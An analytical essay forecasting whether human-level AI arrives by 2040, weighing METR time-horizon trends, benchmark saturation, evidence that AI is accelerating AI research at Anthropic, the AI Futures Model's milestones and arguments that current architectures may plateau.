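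One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems then reach 50 percent success on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 percent success seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80 percent because the tasks AI systems can complete that reliably are shorter, so more of the growth to one month falls in the years when compute grows slowly.

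Those dates already look late. A model that completes week-long tasks in November 2026 needs only about two more doublings to reach month-long tasks, and fast growth before 2028 would leave fewer doublings for later. The acceleration since 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because compute growth did not speed up in proportion. Developers may have found more productive uses for their compute, as reinforcement learning suggests, or AI may now be doing part of the research. The equations exclude the second explanation, and any self-reinforcing acceleration in software, because they assume that experiments, not researchers' labour, limit progress.

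The proportional rule can still be applied to the earlier example, in which compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year after 2028. On a logarithmic scale, that is a drop to about a quarter of the old rate, so four-month doublings become 16-month ones and seven-month doublings become 29-month ones. Starting from 3.1 hours, the task length at 80 percent success then reaches a working year in early 2031 on the faster trend and in the second half of 2040 on the slower one. A forecaster who expects both the slower trend and the slowdown therefore has very little time between that milestone and the deadline.

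### Real work is messier

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and a clear criterion of success. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person with no prior knowledge of the project, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee may need far less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of that employee's work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates fell substantially when people judged the whole result.

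The length of a task does not by itself determine whether a coding agent can do it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI examined how coding agents performed on work that its employees gave them. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models.

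The models were much less reliable in real work than their benchmark results implied. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, the horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times the one OpenAI observed in real work with the same models, and 41 times the one at Google. The best models in September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. An agent that finishes nearly half of three-hour tasks apparently reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

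If the starting point is 12 minutes in October 2026, reaching a working year takes 13.3 doublings. That would happen in early 2031 if each doubling takes four months and in mid-2034 if each takes seven, so a low starting point does not by itself rule out 2040. But it does reduce the longest average doubling time that still meets the deadline to 13 months. Adding the slowdown after 2028 moves the two dates to 2038 and about 2051.

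Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicted. If that continued, the benchmark trend would be a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, even if it described benchmarks well. But four months is a short period, and the measure has problems. One criticism, which Naam responds to, is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of them were, an agent would have to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and its horizon could look very short for reasons unrelated to task length. Employees may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the gain.

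Fields outside software may be further behind. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a thousand times shorter than software's lags by about ten doublings, which is 3.3 years at four months per doubling and 5.8 years at seven. This assumes that every field improves at the same rate, which is doubtful where a computer cannot check the answer. None of METR's tasks involves physical labour, so the trend is relevant to Patel's "most cognitive labor" but barely relevant to HLMI.

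### Whether any horizon equals human level

The working year was a convenient choice of threshold. Requiring ten working years instead adds 3.3 doublings, which delays the date by 13 months at the faster pace and 23 months at the slower. If the exponential trend continues, almost any threshold gives a date before 2040.

However, a finite threshold may be the wrong test. If an AI were as likely as an expert to finish a task of any length, its horizon relative to human performance would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential. That could happen if long projects mostly need the same skills as shorter ones. Someone who can plan a six-month project, notice mistakes and recover from them may need to learn little more to manage a year-long one. METR tested a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, on models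 released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fitted much better.

Human experts also fail at long tasks, so holding an AI to perfect success is too strict. METR discards failed human attempts when it calculates the length of a task. ErnestScribbler found that including these attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, or about half a doubling.

A working-year horizon on METR's scale is not sufficient, because an AI could reach it and still be a poor replacement for an employee. A year in a job includes learning who to ask, what the organisation values and which earlier attempts failed, while a 2,000-hour task with complete instructions includes much less of this.

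The trend also cannot show whether a plateau is approaching, because the early part of a curve that later levels off looks exponential. METR does not fit such a curve because it sees no sign of slowing, and without that sign, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The measurements so far are therefore consistent with a ceiling below human level.

### What exhausted tests show

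ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the third version in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, has had a similar history. Models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems when it appeared in 2024, and AI has since proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

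These results are evidence against the claim that the skills in those tests were beyond the reach of current methods. They are weaker evidence about the overall pace of progress, because under the formula behind the Epoch index, scores on a test can rise from near zero to near the maximum quickly even when capability grows steadily. Going from 5 to 95 percent requires a(C − D) to rise by 5.9. With an illustrative slope of 0.4, capability has to rise by about 15 points, which takes about a year at the current pace.

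A perfect score on ARC-AGI also doesn't mean that a model has the general ability to learn that the puzzles were meant to test. Developers can raise scores by training on similar problems or, as the gap between 70.3 and 100 percent shows, by improving the setup around the model. Test designers also favour questions with definite answers because they are easy to score. Reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of question, so AI is likely to be worst at the work that tests don't measure.

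Once models can answer nearly all of a test's questions correctly, their scores stop rising even if the models are still improving, which can look like a plateau. Evaluators therefore need harder tests ready before that happens, and METR's experience suggests that each new set will take longer to build than the last.

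## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Simple extrapolations treat algorithmic progress as a steady trend sustained by human researchers. If AI does much of the research, the pace depends on how capable AI is, so better AI speeds up progress towards still better AI. Forecasters can then no longer take the rate of algorithmic progress from past data.

Such feedback could largely offset the expected slowdown in computing growth. In the earlier example, training compute grows only 1.4-fold a year after 2028 and algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, so effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year. If AI tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would double three times a year instead of once. Effective compute would then grow 1.4 × 8, or about 11-fold, a year, almost as fast as before the slowdown. This would make the three drivers more likely to produce human-level AI by 2040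 if they can produce it at all, but would have much less effect on whether they can.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

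METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

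That figure depends on the analysis. Other choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone is presumably the better guide. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as an unchanged trend with one jump at the release of Claude Mythos, but this reading is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

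Faster progress alone does not show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and this seemed to come from reasoning models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the latest acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

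Outsiders cannot check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI were redacted. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks was redacted too. The hidden evidence may not be decisive, since METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

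There are still reasons to take the judgment seriously. METR's staff had not expected it, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, whose estimates many forecasters use, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's private view was also close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had substantially sped up research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

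The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if automation is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

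### How much faster researchers work

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up someone's work. Under Greenblatt's strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a company has an uplift of four if it would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which employees had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Such a speedup is worth much more than four times as many employees, because a larger team has to divide the work and coordinate.

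METR has run two experiments to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In early 2025, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. They took about 20 percent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. A second experiment began that August, but as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. As a result, the people who benefited most were probably missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The second experiment estimated that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR considers an underestimate.

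Companies can count output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it implies. In the simplest economic model, a researcher who used to spend a share β of the time on coding, and now produces M times as much code, has an uplift of

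U = M^β

If coding took up half the time, the uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8, assuming AI didn't help with anything else.

The result hardly changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If each is of little use without more of the other, researchers would spend less of their time on coding as it got faster. Coding must then have become at least 23 times faster for output to rise eightfold, and the uplift is 2.75. If coding is a good substitute for other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, so coding needs to be only about four times faster, and the uplift is 3.1.

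Code quality is a bigger problem. In METR's first experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. Researchers may also be writing tools they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone and expects it to be higher if AI also helps with other work. Colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

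The highest estimates come from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in spring 2026, and up to twelvefold in informal polls on the company's chat system in October. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The programmers who misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down are another reason for caution, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do.

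| Evidence | Period | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first experiment | Early 2025 | Tasks took 20% longer |
| METR's second experiment | From August 2025 | 1.04 to 1.2, probably too low |
| Anthropic staff survey | Spring 2026 | 4 |
| Kwa's estimate from code output | Spring 2026 | About 2.5 |
| Anthropic staff polls | October 2026 | Up to 12 |

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the speed of researchers doesn't double the speed of research, because researchers also need computers to run experiments. Greenblatt suggests the following rule, which Kwa uses:

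speed of research = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

With experimental compute unchanged, doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of 3.5. An uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast.

Cotra adds that overall progress depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If each contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three and treats labour and experimental compute as equally important, so the required uplift is the square of that figure, between four and nine. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months of accelerated progress the required uplift may be about ten.

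An uplift of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in October, but far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.5 makes algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast if algorithms contribute half. Models have improved since the spring, and Kwa left out help with work other than coding. But an uplift of ten requires researchers to think, write and make decisions much faster, as well as code faster. Either AI helps with these other tasks far more than outsiders have been able to measure, or something else caused part of the acceleration.

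### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model in which AI capability and research speed feed into each other. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, determines how well AI can write code and how good its research taste is, meaning its skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. Better coding lets a company run more experiments with the computers it has, and better taste makes each experiment more useful. This research improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute and starts the cycle again, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Since August 2026 the model has also included the time it takes to train a new AI before better algorithms bring any benefit, which makes a very sudden acceleration less likely.

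The group uses several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so useful for all research that the company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task and could automate all white-collar work. This is well above Patel's "most cognitive labor", so human-level AI in Patel's sense would probably arrive somewhat earlier.

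The forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The original model based this estimate on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added estimates based on coding uplift and company revenue. The three methods gave similar dates.

Their simple version of the uplift method requires three numbers. The quantity that grows is uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means no help at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, put coding uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

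log2(19 / 1) = 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Changed input | Doublings needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.3 | 6.0 | February 2029 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
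| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Each doubling takes 10 months | 4.2 | Early 2030 |

Even the lowest starting point, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, delays the milestone by only two years. The milestone would fall after 2040 only if each doubling took more than 40 months.

The doubling time is the weakest of the three numbers. It comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 therefore doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because one new model was unusually good, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to more cautious colleagues. They argue that employees' optimism would not distort the trend unless it had grown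 over time. But the starting value is so close to 1 that a small error in it greatly changes the estimated doubling time. If the true uplift had been 1.5 at the start, the excess over 1 would have doubled only 2.6 times. Seven months of exponential growth is also weak evidence for predicting the next two years.

### Events compared with the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, some of the same forecasters had published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed prediction in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and soon builds AI far beyond human ability. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario is a useful test because it gave dates for events that people can now check.

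In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in their scenario. If that continued, developments the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. They were scoring their own prediction, and benchmark results and revenue are easier to score than the later, stranger events that make the scenario important. A delay of this size would make almost no difference to a forecast for 2040.

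Later evidence points in opposite directions. METR inferred an AI-driven acceleration that the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. But Naam calculates that the scenario assumes a time horizon, at 80 percent success, more than 100 times as long as the one OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. The scenario could therefore be roughly right about the speed of research at one company while greatly overestimating how long AI agents can work without help.

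### The November revision

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week in response to METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Progress is at 1.9 times its old rate, and crediting AI with 80 percent of the increase gives roughly 1.7. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 percent chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose.

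They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speedup per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
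| Extending self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The five methods share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All five rely on information from or about Anthropic, and some rely on the same METR estimate. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates would shift at once.

The earliest date deserves particular caution because it treats METR's uncertain estimate as a fact. The group ran its model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In August, even its most aggressive forecast had given such an acceleration less than a 4 percent chance. If METR was ten times as likely to publish such a finding when the acceleration was real as when it was much smaller, a 4 percent chance rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.96), or about 29 percent. The right figure may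 well be higher, because the surprise also suggests that the model was wrong. The group accepts this but has not settled on an explanation. Its overall forecasts are later than February, so it evidently didn't fully accept the filtered result.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings but soon questioned them in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He argues that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute, the computers that researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its earlier trend implied, Greenblatt's model would predict overall progress to be 1.24 times as fast with no change in uplift.

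Tadepalli also finds the self-reported uplift implausible. An uplift of seven, which Tadepalli had earlier used to explain METR's result, would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, to losing access to the latest AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under Greenblatt's rule, losing 30 percent of the compute multiplies the speed of research by 0.7^0.45, or 0.85. An uplift of 1.3 is enough to offset that slowdown, and would accelerate overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent.

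This comparison probably underestimates the total effect of AI, because GPT-5.2 is itself a useful research assistant. But it is relevant to METR's finding, which measures acceleration since about the time of that model. Multiplying the 1.24 from doubled experimental compute by the 1.11 from uplift gives an acceleration of about 1.4, which happens to match METR's estimate for all developers and is near the bottom of its plausible range for Anthropic.

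The doubling of experimental compute is only an assumption, though, and Anthropic may differ from OpenAI. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI could be the indirect cause by giving Anthropic a reason to buy more computing for experiments. The cause matters for a forecast because a company can shift computers from other uses only until it has none left to shift. After that, research can keep accelerating only if AI becomes more useful or the total supply of computing grows faster.

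Tadepalli also objects that Google DeepMind recently caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, although many people believed its internal models were weaker. Catching up should have been difficult if better internal AI gave a company a decisive advantage in research. But Google may have had better internal models than outsiders thought, or may have made up for weaker ones with its large supply of computing power.

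The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will speed up research as much as the task-level figures imply. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI to take over every task that people can specify clearly, while humans keep the work between those tasks, such as deciding what the tasks should be. In Anthropic's own data, no research tasks had yet reached the highest level of automation. Narayanan's argument is a good one against assuming that almost complete automation brings a sudden jump, but it is weaker against a gradual acceleration, since people can complete more projects if each takes less of their time.

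### Diminishing returns and the step to other fields

Feedback does not have to lead to runaway growth. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If the better AI also doubles researchers' productivity, doublings continue at the same pace. If it raises productivity by more than that, progress accelerates even without more people or computers. If it raises productivity by less, progress slows unless the company adds people or computers.

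The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the actual feedback loop is weak, and estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam as arguing that AI can do only short pieces of the research process, that each increase in capability produces a smaller speedup than the last, and that keeping up the pace requires exponentially more computing and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Their model suggests that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

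Naam's September essay also cited the lack of visible acceleration. METR's assessment weakens that point, because Anthropic's unreleased models seem to be improving faster. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But these findings don't refute the argument about diminishing returns, because progress can accelerate while a company is rapidly expanding its spending and computing power, even if the feedback loop could not sustain itself without that expansion.

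Patel offers a more direct reply, which Smith quotes. AI went from unreliable arithmetic to major proofs within a few years because it could practise thousands of times on maths problems whose answers a computer can check. Patel thinks AI research is similar, since a researcher can measure whether a change improves a model. This seems right for many small improvements to training methods. It is less clear for choosing which abilities are worth measuring, or for research that requires a large and expensive training run, which an AI cannot repeat thousands of times.

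Even a Superhuman AI Researcher might not quickly master other kinds of work. Tadepalli thinks people with short and long timelines disagree mainly about this. The AI Futures Model treats the step to AI that outperforms experts in every field as another advance in AI research. Sceptics expect that step to depend on data from outside the AI companies, such as records of how a surgeon's or manager's decisions turned out, which take time to collect however fast the algorithms improve. METR did not study this step, so its assessment gives little reason to change their mind to someone who expected AI to remain limited to tasks with clear answers.

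How much this delay matters for a 2040 deadline depends on its length. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2030, it would have ten years to collect the missing data or find methods that need less of it. In his introduction to Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith wrote that AI in 2040 would be far beyond present systems with or without an intelligence explosion.

The earlier compute calculation shows how much even a weak loop could contribute. With growth slowing after 2028 and a 20 percent chance that no feasible amount of compute is enough, it gave a 66 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of 2040. If AI made overall progress 1.2 times as fast from 2029 onwards, that probability would rise to 73 percent, and a lasting 1.7-fold speedup would raise it to 79 percent. No speedup could raise it above 80 percent, because of the 20 percent chance that compute is never enough.

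## Reasons to think current architectures will plateau

The earlier compute calculations used Cotra's estimate of a 20 percent chance that no feasible amount of compute is enough. Sceptics have given several reasons to expect progress to stall, but they use the word "plateau" for three different things.

An architectural ceiling would stop language models and their near descendants from improving at some skills, however much compute and data developers used. An input slowdown would happen if developers ran short of chips, electricity, money or data, even though the models could still improve. If progress were limited to checkable work, AI would go far beyond people in mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the answer, but improve slowly at work that nobody can score quickly.

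| Hypothesis | What forecasters would see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural ceiling | Results level off while effective compute keeps growing, and all developers stall at about the same point | Larger training runs keep improving the skills in question |
| Input slowdown | A tenfold increase in effective compute brings the usual gain but takes longer to achieve | Spending and chip supply keep growing at the old rate |
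| Limit to checkable work | Scores in mathematics and programming soar while most jobs change slowly | Fields with and without automatic checks improve at similar rates |

In the earlier identity, an architectural ceiling lowers P(drivers suffice) and an input slowdown lowers P(by 2040 | suffice). Progress confined to checkable work could lower either, depending on whether AI would eventually learn the remaining skills from more experience. Constraints on chips, power and money already make some input slowdown likely, so the sceptics' arguments matter mostly for the other two possibilities.

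### Data and generalisation

Patel's Skeptic argued in 2023 that models could not make up for the shortage of text by learning from their own attempts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself because it could tell whether it had won. New reasoning has no such winning condition, and the language models of the time were bad at correcting their own mistakes. The Skeptic also thought that reinforcement learning only brought out skills a model had already picked up from text, since nobody had shown that it could add new ones. The Believer replied that a model only has to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it, even if its judgment is imperfect.

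Developers largely avoided the problem by training on questions whose answers a computer can check. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes the result in mathematics. In 2023 the models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a school competition. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. Nobody had written down a solution to that problem, so it is hard to argue that training only brings out what the text already contained. The Skeptic's question about judging reasoning remains open for work where success can't be checked as clearly as a win at Go.

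The Skeptic also argued that models generalised badly. They had read the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input, yet a model that knew the name of Tom Cruise's mother could fail to name her son. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 solved 1.7 percent and Claude 2 4.8 percent. Google's Gemini Ultra had used almost five times as much compute as GPT-4 without doing noticeably better on standard tests, which looked like the start of a plateau. The Believer thought that Google was behind on algorithms, and saw no reason for a stubborn limit to lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning.

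The Believer was right about Gemini. Later models improved on all these measures, and the best can now finish some programming tasks that take a person a working week. But Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes a less extreme version of the Skeptic's complaint. He admits that anyone shown Gemini 3 in 2020 would have felt certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It could not, and Patel concludes that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. We would expect the large gap that Naam calculated between results on benchmarks and on companies' own work if skills transferred less well than test scores suggest.

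### What AI mathematics shows about new insights

The Believer argued that a model has to understand the world to predict text about it, because the most efficient way to compress a physics textbook is to understand the physics. The Skeptic answered that Einstein was intelligent because he came up with relativity, and that learning the theory doesn't make anyone else more intelligent. A model could therefore contain all human knowledge in compressed form and still be unable to discover anything.

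Mathematics is a good test of this, because nobody can memorise the proof of an unsolved problem and a computer can check the answer. Williams (2026) recounts six months of results in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In September, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In October, the company released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. According to Yates (2026), in *The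 fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the proof also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

These results refute the claim that language models cannot make discoveries. A human expert took part in the last one, though Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

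They do not yet show whether AI can invent new concepts. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, told Patel in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution seems to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If so, the proof should contain one or the other. But Williams thinks the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Golden that he did not yet understand it. Tao also said in the interview that AI had so far made mathematics papers richer and broader, but not deeper.

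Some philosophers of mathematics consider this lack of understanding decisive. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it matters little for a forecast of what AI can do, because an engineer or another AI can rely on a correct result without understanding the proof.

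The philosopher Toby Ord raises a more relevant objection in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, written in August before the largest results. He points out that proof comes after someone has chosen a question. There are more possible one-line mathematical statements than particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the unit distance problem by working through them in turn. Good mathematicians go almost directly to the important questions, and the greatest opened whole fields, such as probability theory, that let people ask questions nobody could have stated before. Ord found very little evidence either way about whether AI can do this, partly because no benchmark measures it. Without such a measure, the skill is also hard to teach, because reinforcement learning needs a score to reward.

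Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. If a theorem takes n bits to write down, the yes-or-no question behind it already contains n − 1 of them, because the answer adds only one. By this measure, posing the Riemann hypothesis was nearly all the work. But the number of bits is a poor guide to difficulty, since the question fits on one line but took 167 years to answer. Ord also gives the answer a larger share when the question asks for a proof, because a proof takes many bits to write down.

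Patel replies to Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask profound questions, so the missing ability may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Patel thinks this ability matters even less in AI research, because AI companies want better models, while mathematicians prove conjectures mainly to understand something. But a science sometimes has to work out what to measure, as biology did before anyone had the concept of a gene.

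In June 2026, Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed with Patel the related difficulty that it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile. No developer can run reinforcement learning on a reward that arrives after a hundred years. But human mathematicians don't wait that long either, because they develop taste from the history of their subject. Models are trained on the same history, though it is unknown whether that is enough for them to develop taste too.

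People also disagree about how far these methods extend beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams thinks AI might keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, because a wedding plan is hard to test. The mathematical results are strong evidence against a ceiling on reasoning, but we would expect them whether or not AI progress is limited to work that can be checked.

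### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever compared models to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but is likely to have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. Poor generalisation would explain why models can win these contests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

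One reply is that evolution gave people a long head start. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. But people also learn algebra and programming from little data, and their ancestors did neither, so the advantage seems to come from how people learn as well as what they are born with.

A second reply is that the comparison understates how much data people receive. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as a large language model is trained on. By this measure, the child isn't obviously the more efficient learner. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind learn to speak and reason without it.

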